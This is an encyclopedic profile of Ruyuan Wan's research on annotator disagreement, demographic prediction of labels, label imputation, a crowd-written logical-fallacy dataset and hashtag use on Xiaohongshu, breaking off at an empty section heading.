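# Ruyuan Wan's research on annotation, disagreement and human values

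## Career, collaborators and the problem of disagreeing annotators

Ruyuan Wan is a doctoral student in informatics at Pennsylvania State University who studies why people disagree when they label text, and what developers of AI systems should do with that disagreement. Her work lies between natural language processing (NLP), which builds software to handle human language, and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. In November 2026, her directory entry at Penn State's College of Information Sciences and Technology (IST) listed her in the 2024 doctoral cohort, advised by Ting-Hao "Kenneth" Huang. In July 2026 she was one of nine organizers of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, a meeting about how AI systems might reflect the conflicting values of different populations.

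### Two votes against one

Annotation means assigning labels to data, such as "offensive" to a social media post, so that developers can train or test a model on the labeled examples. Several annotators, often paid crowd workers, usually label each item. When they disagree, most developers use majority vote, treating the label that most annotators chose as correct and discarding the rest.

In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) give the example of a post, from a public dataset of social media posts, claiming that abortion, contraceptives and feminism are all part of a plan to lower the population. Two liberal white women, aged 32 and 34, labeled it inoffensive, while a moderately liberal Hispanic woman, aged 29, labeled it offensive. Majority vote reduces the three judgments to the single label "inoffensive", so a model trained on that label gets the same signal as it would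 from a post that no annotator found offensive.

One dissenting vote shows nothing about Hispanic women in general, and it may have had nothing to do with ethnicity. It may even have been a misclick. Majority vote is meant to remove such mistakes, and on many tasks there is a good case for it. If three people mark whether a sentence contains a date and only one says no, that person has probably made a mistake, and the vote removes it. Judging offensiveness, however, is a subjective task, meaning one on which reasonable people can differ. For such tasks, Wan and her co-authors take up an idea of the linguist Cecilia Alm, who proposed in 2011 to speak of acceptable answers instead of correct ones. If two answers are acceptable, a majority vote chooses between them without correcting an error.

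A majority vote among a few annotators is also a rather unreliable guide to what most people think. Suppose 60 percent of a population would call a post inoffensive and 40 percent would call it offensive. If three people are drawn at random, the chance that at least two say "offensive" is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or about 35 percent, so the official label is the minority view in roughly one draw out of three. The chance that all three agree is 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28 percent, and in those draws a divisive post looks uncontroversial. With five annotators, the minority view still wins about 32 percent of the time.

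Real annotators are not a random sample either. Wan and colleagues point out that many public datasets carry no information about who labeled them, and that where developers did collect it, white annotators often dominate. Adding more people from the same pool makes the vote steadier but not more representative. Whether annotators agree may therefore depend on the text, which might divide almost any group, or on who happened to get the job. Much of Wan's early research is about telling these two causes apart.

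Social scientists use the term positionality for the background, experience, values and beliefs from which a person interprets data. An annotator's positionality can greatly affect their labels. Wan and her co-authors cite a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators with higher scores on a measure of racist beliefs were more likely to label African American English as toxic. The finding is a good argument against trusting whichever majority a crowdsourcing site supplies, but it also makes it harder to justify keeping every minority label, since some of those labels will reflect prejudice.

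Other researchers had sought alternatives to majority vote before Wan. Aida Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran trained a model to predict each annotator's judgment as a separate subtask, and it performed as well as or better than a model trained on aggregated labels. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", in which the developer openly chooses which groups of people determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions. Both approaches still produce a final decision, but unlike majority vote, they keep the separate judgments available until then.

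In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) contrast the usual treatment of annotator disagreement as noise with another approach, that of qualitative data analysis. In this social-science practice, researchers interpret text through codes, or category labels, that they develop, discuss and revise as they read. When two researchers code a passage differently, they treat the difference as worth discussing and may change the codes as a result.

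Disagreement among annotators began to matter more when chatbots came to depend on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers use those judgments to train the model to give the kind of answer people preferred. Each comparison is an annotation, and many are subjective. For example, a blunt reply about a medical risk may strike one reader as honest and another as callous. If developers pool the judgments into one preference, every user gets a model trained toward that preference. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems that reflect many people's differing values instead of one averaged preference. The organizers of ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* start from the view that current alignment methods do not capture the range of values people hold.

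### Minnesota, 2016 to 2022

Wan (2024), in *Ruyuan Wan CV*, lists three degrees from the University of Minnesota: a B.A. in statistics, an M.A. in linguistics and an M.S. in data science. She names Svetlana "Lana" Yarosh and Dongyeop Kang as her advisers there.

Wan worked first with Yarosh, her graduate adviser. The University of Minnesota reported in *M.S. student receives Outstanding Poster recognition at CSCW 2020* (2020) that Wan had finished her B.A. in 2018 and was a data science student and a research assistant in GroupLens, a Minnesota lab that studies online communities and recommender systems. With Yarosh and the doctoral student Zachary Levonian, she had studied whether likes and comments affect how long people stay on CaringBridge, a nonprofit site where patients and their families post health updates. The poster chairs of CSCW, a leading conference on computer-supported cooperative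 work, ranked the work among the year's top two submissions. Wan told the university that she was "still exploring" whether her interests were "in academia or industry".

Wan also held four internships between 2019 and early 2022, at the Michael J. Fox Foundation for Parkinson's Research, the water and hygiene company Ecolab, the Chinese technology company Tencent, and Samsung Research America. The first three were in data science. At Samsung she did NLP research, building a model to identify which words in a long dialogue refer to the same person or thing.

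In the same period, Wan joined two health-informatics projects. Her dblp bibliography lists a paper on a conversational agent for questions about dietary supplements and a systematic review of AI research on social determinants of health in electronic health records. Rui Zhang is the last author on both, and Esha Singh and Anusha Bompelli also worked on both. Neither project deals with annotator disagreement, and Wan has not published with this group since 2022.

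Kang arrived at Minnesota in 2021, near the end of Wan's time there. He leads Minnesota NLP, a group that aims at "human-centered language technologies" and draws on linguistics and the social and cognitive sciences. *CV Dongyeop Kang* (Kang, 2023) lists Wan as a former master's student in linguistics. Kang served on the committee for her thesis, *Riddikulus*, which was about detecting persuasion techniques in memes.

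According to a footnote in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan and her co-author Jaehyung Kim did the work while they were at Kang's Minnesota lab, where Kim was a visiting doctoral student. By the time the paper appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2023, Wan had moved to the University of Notre Dame. The title page therefore lists her under Notre Dame and Kim under KAIST, a Korean university, with only Kang under Minnesota. Kang shared Wan's interest in human disagreement and gave invited talks on modeling it at Google and Microsoft Research in the first half of 2023.

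Wan kept working with Kang after leaving the Minnesota group Kang leads, where she was a master's student. *User or Labor* (Wan, Etori and colleagues, 2022) asks whether NLP researchers who speak of "humans" mean people the machine serves or people who work for the machine. Wan wrote it with Kang and her new adviser at Notre Dame, among others. In 2023 she worked with London Lowmanstone and Risako Owan, two doctoral students in Kang's group, on a paper about filling in missing annotations. Wan and Kang also helped organize the first Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2024 and its successor at ICML in 2026.

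### Notre Dame and Penn State

Public descriptions of her two years at Notre Dame, from 2022 to 2024, differ. The University of Notre Dame, on its page *Ruyuan Wan*, described her as a second-year PhD student in computer science and engineering, and Kang also recorded her next step as a Notre Dame doctorate. Her own CV lists only an M.S. in that subject. The Lucy Institute, a data science center at Notre Dame that had chosen her as a graduate scholar, reports in its profile *Ruyuan Wan* that she received the M.S. in 2024 and is now a PhD student at Penn State. So she entered Notre Dame's doctoral program but left it with a master's degree.

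Karla Badillo-Urquiola advised Wan at Notre Dame and influenced her choice of subjects, which included the online safety of teenagers, AI systems for the Global South and ways for communities to take part in data-driven decisions. Wan also did more HCI work in these years. She assisted with a course on ethical and professional issues in computing, and she chaired the "Politics of Datasets" session at CHI 2024, the main HCI conference.

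At Penn State, Huang became her adviser and a regular co-author. Their first joint publication, with Min-Hsuan Yeh, was CoCoLoFa, a 2024 dataset of news comments that contain logical fallacies. In a profile for its graduate traineeship in linguistic diversity, Penn State describes her subject broadly as communication among people and between people and AI. It lists disagreement over subjective data alongside fallacies in misinformation and the ways people adapt to social platforms.

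The table below groups her work by subject and gives her main collaborators on each.

| Subject | Years of publication | Main collaborators | Wan's university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online health communities | 2020 | Svetlana Yarosh, Zachary Levonian | Minnesota |
| Health informatics | 2021–2022 | Rui Zhang, Anusha Bompelli, Esha Singh | Minnesota |
| Roles of people in NLP systems | 2022 | Dongyeop Kang, Karla Badillo-Urquiola, Naome Etori | Notre Dame |
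| Predicting annotations and disagreement | 2023 | Kang, Jaehyung Kim, London Lowmanstone, Risako Owan; separately, Badillo-Urquiola | Minnesota, then Notre Dame |
| Online safety, communities and culture | 2023–2024 | Badillo-Urquiola, Zainab Agha, Pamela Wisniewski, Oghenemaro Anuyah | Notre Dame |
| Writing with AI | 2024 | Simret Gebreegziabher, Toby Jia-Jun Li, Badillo-Urquiola | Notre Dame |
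| Logical fallacies in news comments | 2024 | Ting-Hao Huang, Min-Hsuan Yeh | Penn State |
| Hashtags and audiences on social media | 2025 | Huang, Li, Qunfang Wu, Lingbo Tong, Tiffany Knearem | Penn State |
| Qualitative analysis and annotation | 2024–2025 | Jie Gao, Huang, Haonan Wang | Notre Dame, then Penn State |
| Pluralistic alignment workshops | 2024–2026 | Kang, Maarten Sap, Amy Zhang | Penn State |

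Annotator disagreement is the only subject Wan has researched at all three universities, and her co-authors changed along with her methods. She and Kang's group trained language models to predict where annotators would disagree. In 2023, she and Badillo-Urquiola entered a task on learning from disagreement at SemEval, a yearly competition for language-processing systems. She turned to qualitative analysis in a 2024 CHI workshop paper with Gao, and Huang joined them for the fuller version in 2025.

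## Experiments on predicting disagreement

Three of Wan's 2023 publications report experiments on predicting how annotators will label a text or how much they will disagree about it. The experiments are dated because they use language models that are several generations old, but their underlying question, whether knowing who the annotators are helps a model predict their disagreement, is still open. In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang concluded that it does, but their results only partly support this.

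### Disagreement as the thing to predict

Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict how much annotators disagree about whether a text is offensive, rather than the majority label that a typical classifier predicts. They defined disagreement in two ways, both based on r, the share of annotators who chose the most common label. The binary label is 0 if everyone agreed (r = 1) and 1 if anyone dissented. The continuous label is 1 − r. With five annotators, a 4-to-1 vote and a 3-to-2 vote both get a binary label of 1, but their continuous labels are 1/5 and 2/5.

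The continuous label can never reach 1 under this formula, because the most popular answer always has at least one vote. But one of the paper's example posts has a collected disagreement of exactly 1, so some labels may not have been computed as described.

The votes came from five public datasets. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), three annotators judged whether each social media post could offend anyone. The other four have five annotators per item:

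- Social Chemistry 101, on how many people would agree with a rule of behavior
- Scruples Dilemmas, on which of two actions is less ethical
- DynaSent, on whether a Yelp review is positive, negative or neutral
- Wikipedia Politeness, on how polite an editor's request is

Social Chemistry is an odd fit because its annotators estimate other people's opinions of a rule, on a scale from "almost no one believes" to "universally true", with "controversial" as one of the options. If all five annotators choose "controversial", the disagreement label is 0. The label therefore measures whether annotators agree about public opinion, not whether they agree with the rule themselves.

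Wan and colleagues built the predictor by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which means they trained it further on their own task. The training minimized the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model's output and the disagreement label. They also report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. F1 needs categories, so for the continuous label they had to convert each output to a value such as 0, 0.33 or 0.67.

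With the text alone and the continuous label, F1 was 66.0 on SBIC, 56.8 on Politeness, 52.3 on Social Chemistry, 34.2 on Dilemmas and 11.8 on DynaSent. The squared error on SBIC was 0.086, or a typical error of about 0.29, which is nearly as large as the gap between a unanimous vote and a 2-to-1 vote.

With the binary label, the model answered 0 for every text in Social Chemistry and Dilemmas and had an F1 of 0. Wan and colleagues conclude that the binary label is unreliable for those two datasets. On Social Chemistry, at least, the training seems the likelier cause. The squared error there was 0.905, which for a model that always answers 0 is the share of texts with a dissenter, so a model that always answered 1 would have had an F1 of about 95.

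### What the demographics added

Only SBIC and Social Chemistry include annotators' demographics, so Wan and colleagues tested the use of this information on those two datasets. They put it before the text, either as a template ("age: 22, politics: liberal, race: white, gender: woman") or as a sentence. In the group format, each text appears once, after the details of everyone who labeled it. In the personal format, each text appears once per annotator, with only that annotator's details, but the target is still the disagreement among everyone who labeled the text.

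The table gives the results for the continuous label. A range covers the template and the sentence version.

| Input | SBIC, F1 | SBIC, squared error | Social Chemistry, F1 | Social Chemistry, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 66.0 | 0.086 | 52.3 | 0.056 |
| Text and group demographics | 64.6–65.4 | 0.086–0.087 | 14.6–16.9 | 0.065–0.073 |
| Text and personal demographics | 85.6 | 0.033 | 48.8–50.7 | 0.009 |
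| Personal demographics alone | 32.3 | 0.172 | 14.0 | 0.134 |

The abstract's claim that demographics help to predict disagreement holds only for the personal format. In the group format, adding demographics made no real difference on SBIC and made predictions much worse on Social Chemistry. Even in the personal format, predictions on Social Chemistry improved only by squared error, while F1 fell slightly. The paper does not explain that mismatch.

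It is surprising that the personal format works better, since it describes only one member of the panel to the model, while the group format describes the whole panel. Wan and colleagues suggest that the personal format may imitate how annotation works, with each person labeling alone. They also mention that it multiplies the number of training examples, which amounts to oversampling.

The copies could do more damage if they put the same text in both the training and test data. Suppose the authors made the copies first and then put a random 80 percent of the rows into the training data. For a test row from a Social Chemistry text with five annotators, the chance that at least one of the other four copies is in the training data would be 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 percent. The model could then recognize the text and repeat the target it had memorized, without using the demographics. This could not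 happen if the authors kept all copies of a text on one side of the split.

Neither the paper nor the code documentation shows which they did. The README of Wan and colleagues' code repository lists the models and datasets but does not describe the split, and neither does the card for *SBIC_Disagreement*, the SBIC data that Wan, Kim and Kang released. Wan's upload of the Dilemmas data, *Dilemmas_Disagreement*, has fixed training, validation and test sets, but that dataset has no demographics and so needs no copies.

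One result in the paper's appendix makes it plausible that the improvement came from memorized texts. On Social Chemistry, Wan and colleagues also tried the personal format with a single attribute. Gender alone reduced the squared error from 0.056 to 0.008, and race alone reduced it to 0.009. Since 89 percent of the annotators were white, knowing that one of the five was white barely helps a model predict how the panel voted. F1 was also identical, at 47.04, whether the attribute was education, race or gender. If the attribute hardly matters, the improvement probably comes from something all these versions share, such as the repeated texts. Wan and colleagues could have tested this by repeating each text without any demographics or by shuffling the demographics among annotators, but the paper includes neither control.

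### Simulated annotators

Wan and her co-authors also wanted to know whether a given disagreement came from the text or from the people who labeled it. They combined four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges into 140 artificial profiles. They sampled 600 texts from each of the two datasets, attached every profile to every text, and had the trained model predict the disagreement. They attribute the disagreement to the annotators if the 140 predictions for a text vary widely and lie far from the real label, and to the text if the predictions vary little and stay close to the label.

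Wan and colleagues' main example is a rule from Social Chemistry, "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family." The real annotators' disagreement was 0.5, but the predicted disagreement averaged 0.04 across the 140 profiles. Wan and colleagues interpret such outliers as cases where the disagreement would change if the annotators changed.

The simulation can't support that reading, because it only varies the model's input and collects no annotations from new people. The 0.04 is an average over all profiles, including ones much like the real annotators', so the model may have predicted from the wording alone that nobody would object to the rule. That prediction could even be right, if the original votes were careless. Many of the profiles also describe people who were rare in the training data. The Social Chemistry annotators were 55 percent women and 45 percent men, so the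 predictions for non-binary and transgender annotators are based on almost no data. Small variation across profiles could mean that a text divides every group to a similar degree, or only that the profile has little effect on the model's predictions.

Wan and colleagues propose two uses for their predictor. A developer could hire one or two annotators for texts with low predicted disagreement and five or more for texts with high predicted disagreement. This would save money, but where the model wrongly predicts agreement, there would be too few annotators to reveal the mistake. The developer could also use simulated profiles to find controversial texts and decide what kinds of people should label them.

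Wan and colleagues warn that demographics are private information that developers should collect with care, and that systems trained on them might develop a new bias toward certain groups. In the appendix, they add that predicting from demographics alone could mislead people into assuming that members of a group always hold the same opinion.

### Filling in the missing labels

Most annotators label only a small part of a dataset. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) treated the dataset as a table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator, and used predictions to fill in the missing labels, a process called imputation. It requires no demographic information about the annotators. It relies on the assumption that people who labeled the same texts alike will also agree on other texts, much as a film site recommends what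 similar viewers enjoyed.

The version of SBIC used in the experiments has 45,223 posts and 304 annotators but only three labels per post. A complete table would have one label per annotator for each post, so imputation has to fill in about 99 percent of the entries.

They compared three methods on six datasets. Two were matrix factorization methods from recommender systems. One used kernels, and the other, neural collaborative filtering (NCF), used neural networks. The third method was a multitask network with a separate output for each annotator. To check accuracy, they withheld 5 percent of the real labels. NCF had the lowest error on four datasets and the multitask network on two. On the sentiment data, where labels run from −2 to 2, NCF's root mean squared error was 0.90, almost one step on the scale.

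NCF lowered the variance of the labels on every dataset, making the imputed annotators more alike than the real ones. This is the more worrying result for anyone who wants to preserve disagreement. Training on imputed labels also gave no general benefit. On the politeness data, the multitask model's F1 for the majority label fell from 0.38 with the original labels to 0.22 with NCF's additions.

Imputation did seem to help in one experiment. Lowmanstone and colleagues took the 30 annotators with the fewest labels in each dataset and asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to predict one withheld label for each. The prompt contained up to 30 of the person's real labels, 30 imputed ones, or both. With imputed labels only, F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.60 on sentiment and from 0.49 to 0.65 on a five-annotator subset of Social Chemistry, but fell from 0.14 to 0.07 on politeness. The gains on the other three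 datasets were 0.01 to 0.03, about as much as one changed answer out of 30 would produce. Even the larger gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers reported only the best-scoring prompt for each condition. Using both kinds of labels was usually worse than using imputed ones alone, and the researchers say they need more data to explain why.

The paper's ethics statement warns that developers who can generate opinions may stop asking people for them, and then mistake the synthetic answers for what people think. It also calls for developers to obtain consent before modeling individuals.

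*SimLabel*, a paper by Zhang, Lian and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference, continues this line of work without demographics. It measures how similar two annotators are with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance. When an annotator has not labeled an item, the method averages the predictions for the annotators who have, giving more weight to similar ones, and trains that annotator's model on the result. It adds predictions above a confidence threshold to the dataset as if they were real labels, then recalculates the similarities and repeats the process. Zhang, Lian and colleagues tested it on videos of emotional expressions, including a new set in which each of ten annotators had skipped between 76 and 91 percent of the items. Each round might well make annotators look more alike, the same loss of variety that Lowmanstone and colleagues had measured.

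In Wan's third experiment of 2023, she and Badillo-Urquiola looked at annotator demographics and task difficulty for their entry to SemEval's Task 11, Learning with Disagreements. The organizers supplied four datasets of derogatory text, three in English and one in Arabic. For one of them, random groups of five workers from a pool of 819 had labeled tweets for offensiveness. According to Lowmanstone and colleagues, the organizers scored each system on the majority label and on the split of the votes, such as "80 percent offensive", but not on predictions for individual annotators. A good result therefore could not show that a system could predict which annotators would dissent.

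Fine-tuned models with demographic inputs were still competitive in the 2025 edition of LeWiDi, where Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues used them to take fourth place overall (*McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*). Combining several demographic attributes improved the models' predictions on all four tasks, though in some cases a single attribute did best.

### Later evidence on demographics

Demographic groups differ in their average judgments. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built the POPQUORN dataset with annotators recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 annotators rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. For the same comment, Black annotators' ratings were on average 0.29 points higher than white annotators', and those of people aged 60 to 64 were 0.31 points higher than the youngest group's. Men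 and women did not differ significantly. The gaps by race and age are large enough to bias a dataset whose annotators are mostly white, but they are small compared with the differences between individuals, and they are little help in predicting how any one person will label a given comment.

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei, Jurgens and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict individual annotators' labels. They used 147,297 labels from five datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. When the test texts were new but the annotators had appeared in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID did not improve them further. When the annotators were also new, demographics barely helped.

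The paper explains this by comparing annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with annotators who shared a common one. Demographics improved predictions mainly for annotators with unique combinations. The model was using a description such as "a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" to identify a particular person whose habits it had learned, and had learned almost nothing about Hispanic women in general. The same could have happened in Wan's SBIC experiment, where the profiles included exact age and political leaning and must often have identified a single worker.

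Demographics do sometimes help with new people, however. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) cite Wan's paper among those that treat demographics as a useful signal, and ask when they are. They trained models on 1,400 random splits of a hate-speech dataset, keeping both the test comments and the test annotators out of training. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Demographics tended to help when annotators mostly agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. In one favorable setup, real demographics raised AUC from 64.73 to 66.01 percent, while shuffled demographics lowered it to 64.54. In an unfavorable one, real demographics did not change it. The shuffled control makes the small gain in the favorable setup more convincing than the much larger one in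 Wan's paper.

The newest results suggest that any single demographic attribute may explain little of why annotators disagree. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each judgment into three parts: how most people see the text, a shift due to the annotator's demographics, and a personal remainder that demographics cannot explain. Across three datasets, no single attribute accounted for more than 6.2 percent of the variation among annotators of the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

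Averaging makes the small shift easier to see. If the personal remainder has variance σ², its average over n annotators has variance σ²/n. For a yes-or-no question that divides people 70 to 30, σ² is about 0.21. An improvement of 0.01 is hard to detect against that, but averaging over 81 annotators reduces the variance to 0.0026, well below the improvement. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned models to reason about an annotator's demographics. Accuracy for individuals fell slightly, from 0.583 to 0.565, but the squared error for the average judgment of all annotators improved from 0.120 to 0.075.

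*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Wan's goal of predicting disagreement than predicting an average does. Its model, DiADEM, learns how much weight to give each demographic attribute, and its training penalizes errors in predicting how much an item's labels vary. DiADEM beat neural baselines and prompted language models on two datasets, one about chatbot safety and one about political offense. The paper also reports that prompted models failed to reproduce the structure of human disagreement even when they reasoned step by step.

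None of this validates the 2023 result, but it does make Wan's choice of what to predict look better than her choice of input format. A panel's disagreement is a property of a group, and demographics now seem to carry some information about groups, though they carry very little about individuals. Wan has since argued for recording more of an annotator's positionality than demographics.

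## Studies of people writing, labeling and posting online

Wan and her co-authors ran their 2023 prediction experiments on labels that other researchers had collected. In most of her later empirical studies, they worked directly with people. They paid crowd workers to write comments, interviewed users of a Chinese social media app and asked teenagers how to test safety features.

### Writing fallacies to order

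A logical fallacy is an error of reasoning, often inside an argument that sounds convincing. A slippery slope, for example, claims that one small step will lead to disaster. Labeled examples are expensive to collect because annotators have to read many comments to find a few fallacious ones. For *CoCoLoFa*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) instead chose the fallacy first and paid workers to write a comment containing it. Their dataset has 7,706 comments by 143 workers on 648 news articles, and was the largest known English dataset of logical fallacies when it came out.

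The articles came from the news site Global Voices and covered contentious subjects such as women's rights and police brutality. For each article, the researchers recruited 12 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Each worker went through four steps:

1. The worker reads the article and any comments that earlier workers have left under it.
2. The worker answers three multiple-choice questions about the article. The system shuts out anyone who scores below 60 percent for 24 hours.
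3. The interface shows the definition of one of eight fallacies, and the worker drafts a comment that commits it. Some workers instead have to write a comment without a fallacy.
4. The worker presses a button to send the draft to GPT-4, which returns advice and an example. The worker can revise the draft and ask again, up to five times in all. The interface blocks copying and pasting, so workers have to type everything themselves.

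Each comment is labeled with what its writer was assigned to write. Yeh and colleagues removed off-topic and repetitive comments, but had experts check only 237 comments for the fallacies.

The two experts, both with doctorates in linguistics, often disagreed. Averaged over the eight fallacies and "none", Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 between the two experts. Between each expert and the dataset's labels, it was 0.57 and 0.46. The experts agreed fairly well about slippery slopes (0.68) but poorly about hasty generalizations (0.21). Most of their disagreements were about whether a comment was fallacious at all. The paper's abstract calls the labels reliable, which seems generous, although the experts agreed even less on a sample of real Reddit comments (0.38).

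A comment about abortion law argued that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy means. One expert labeled the comment a fallacy, while the other considered it a legitimate way to define democracy. Yeh and colleagues ask whether the writer, the reader or an outsider should decide such cases, and they recommend that future annotators give a reason for every label. CoCoLoFa records only the writer's assignment for most comments, so it is not very useful for studying how readers disagree.

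Yeh and colleagues then trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on part of the dataset and tested them on comments about other articles. BERT detected whether a comment was fallacious with an F1 of 0.86. RoBERTa, which had to name the type of fallacy in comments already known to contain one, reached 0.87. GPT-4o, given only a prompt, scored at best 0.79 and 0.85 on the two tasks. The comparison is dated, since GPT-4o is now several generations old, and it was somewhat uneven because the smaller models had learned from thousands of comments that workers wrote under the same instructions.

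GPT-4o's F1 score for detecting fallacies was barely higher than that of a program that called every comment fallacious. In the test set, 481 of 798 comments have a fallacy label, so such a program would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75.

BERT was clearly better, but it may have learned how people write when they have to produce a fallacy on demand, rather than how to recognize bad reasoning. It matched the dataset's labels much better than experts did. Its precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.89 imply a kappa of about 0.62 with those labels, while the two linguists' kappas were only 0.40 and 0.23 on the same yes-or-no question, though for a different sample of comments.

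The results on real comments fit this suspicion. Yeh and colleagues hired one of the experts to label 500 comments from the *New York Times* website. The table compares F1 scores for detection, counting only the eight fallacies in the last column.

| Model | CoCoLoFa | Reddit | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on CoCoLoFa | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| BERT trained on Reddit | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
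| GPT-4o, prompt without examples | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

BERT trained on CoCoLoFa had a precision of 0.18 on the newspaper comments, so about four out of five comments it flagged were false alarms by the expert's judgment. That judgment is uncertain, since a second expert who labeled 250 of the comments agreed with the first only weakly (kappa 0.22). CoCoLoFa still seems better to train on than the Reddit data for this purpose, but the 0.86 is weak evidence of how well a detector would do in a real comment section.

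### When the model suggests the label

GPT-4's part in CoCoLoFa raises the question of how much a model's help changes what annotators produce. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this for labeling in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study Wan did not work on. In the published version, 350 crowd workers read excerpts from recorded community conversations and marked which themes applied. The main set was 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels and five annotators per excerpt. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw labels GPT-4 suggested, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

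The annotators followed most of GPT-4's suggestions. When they worked without seeing them, a majority of the five chose only 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When they saw the suggestions, a majority chose between 81 and 87 percent. They did not work faster, but they felt more confident.

This changed what the data seemed to show. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data applied to 4 excerpts without assistance and 19 with it. GPT-4 also appeared more accurate, with an average F1 of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels it had helped to produce. Agreement among annotators rose too, so a researcher who takes agreement as a sign of quality would have mistaken the distorted labels for better ones.

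The experiment cannot show that the assisted labels were worse, because Schroeder and colleagues had no correct answers to compare them with except the majority labels from unassisted annotators. Some suggestions may have included themes that annotators had missed. The researchers also acknowledge that specialists might resist suggestions more than crowd workers do.

In CoCoLoFa, GPT-4 advised workers on their draft comments. The researchers had fixed each comment's label beforehand, so the advice could change only the text. Workers asked for advice 1.39 times per comment on average and followed it completely in 3 percent of comments. The average similarity between a comment and GPT-4's last suggestion was 0.35, where 1 means identical wording.

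However, those figures measure copied wording, so a worker who rephrased GPT-4's argument would still get a low similarity score. Yeh and colleagues had no group of workers who wrote unaided, so they could not measure whether the advice made the arguments more alike. GPT-4o's scores may also still be somewhat inflated. If GPT-4's advice shaped how workers wrote slippery slope comments, those comments were probably easier for GPT-4o, a closely related model, to classify.

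### Hashtags that keep an audience away

In *Hashtag Re-Appropriation for Audience Control on Recommendation-Driven Social Media Xiaohongshu (rednote)* (2025), joint first authors Wan and Lingbo Tong and four coauthors studied people who deliberately mislabel their own posts. Xiaohongshu is a Chinese app with more than 200 million monthly users, most of them women. Its main page shows posts that an algorithm selects from the whole platform based on each user's interests and past behavior. A woman who posts a photo can block particular accounts, but she has no setting to hide it from men she has never encountered.

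Some women began using hashtags to get around this, since the algorithm uses them to predict who might be interested in a post. They tagged selfies, outfits and career questions with "baby supplemental food", reasoning that men take little interest in feeding babies, so the algorithm would not show them the posts.

Wan and colleagues collected 5,800 posts between February and April 2024. Of these, 3,311 had the baby food hashtag, and the rest had related hashtags or popular general ones for comparison. GPT-4o-mini labeled the posts with the baby food hashtag by title and classified 85 percent as being about something else. Two of the researchers had labeled 100 posts by hand to check the model, which was right 94 percent of the time. Their kappa with each other was 0.977, far higher than the linguists' agreement on fallacies, which are more subjective to label than whether a title is about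 baby food.

The largest group of posts in the 85 percent was about other kinds of food, and some posts were advertisements or used a popular hashtag to attract viewers. The figure is therefore not a count of posts meant to keep men away.

To study motives, the researchers interviewed 17 women and 7 men for about an hour each. All the women had experienced unpleasant comments, messages or worse from men online. Many had found the app's reporting and blocking tools useless, and several resented an advertisement that had used women's pictures to attract men from a sports forum. As the baby food hashtag became famous, men and advertisers started using it, and some women switched to others, such as "male sterilization". One interviewee found that hashtag too confrontational, and posts with it contained more angry words than posts with any of the others.

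Whether the trick worked is much less certain. Two women reported fewer views and fewer messages from men. A third used the hashtag on a bikini photo and got more than 20,000 views, mostly from men, and so many harassing comments that she deleted it. The researchers had no data on who saw the posts. Wan and colleagues write that the variety of topics under the hashtag demonstrates its effect in blocking men, but the topics only show what people posted. The first two women may have received fewer messages from men simply because their posts got fewer views, and both suspected that the platform was limiting posts with the hashtag. Testing the trick would require comparing the audiences of similar posts with and without the hashtag.

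The interviews are better evidence of why women did this. Three authors, all Chinese women who use the app, coded the first interview separately and then discussed their codes, and two of them kept revising the codes together. Wan recommends this kind of qualitative analysis to people who annotate data. But 24 volunteers, 18 of them recruited through the app itself, cannot show how common their views are. Liang, Zhang and Ye's later study of the same hashtag, *#Baby Supplementary Food as Cyber Shield* (2026), found that users also built solidarity through it, calling themselves "babies" or "pet mothers". One of Wan's interviewees had similarly said that the hashtag helped her recognize allies.

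Wan and colleagues propose a feature called dynamic audience control. A user could enter a topic such as misogyny, and the platform would hide her posts from accounts that promote it. Nobody has tested the idea, and it would depend on how accurately the platform classified accounts. The hashtag relies on a guess about what men in general like, while this feature would use what each person had posted. That is an advantage because the research on annotators suggests that demographics are a poor guide to individuals.

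### Online safety and online support

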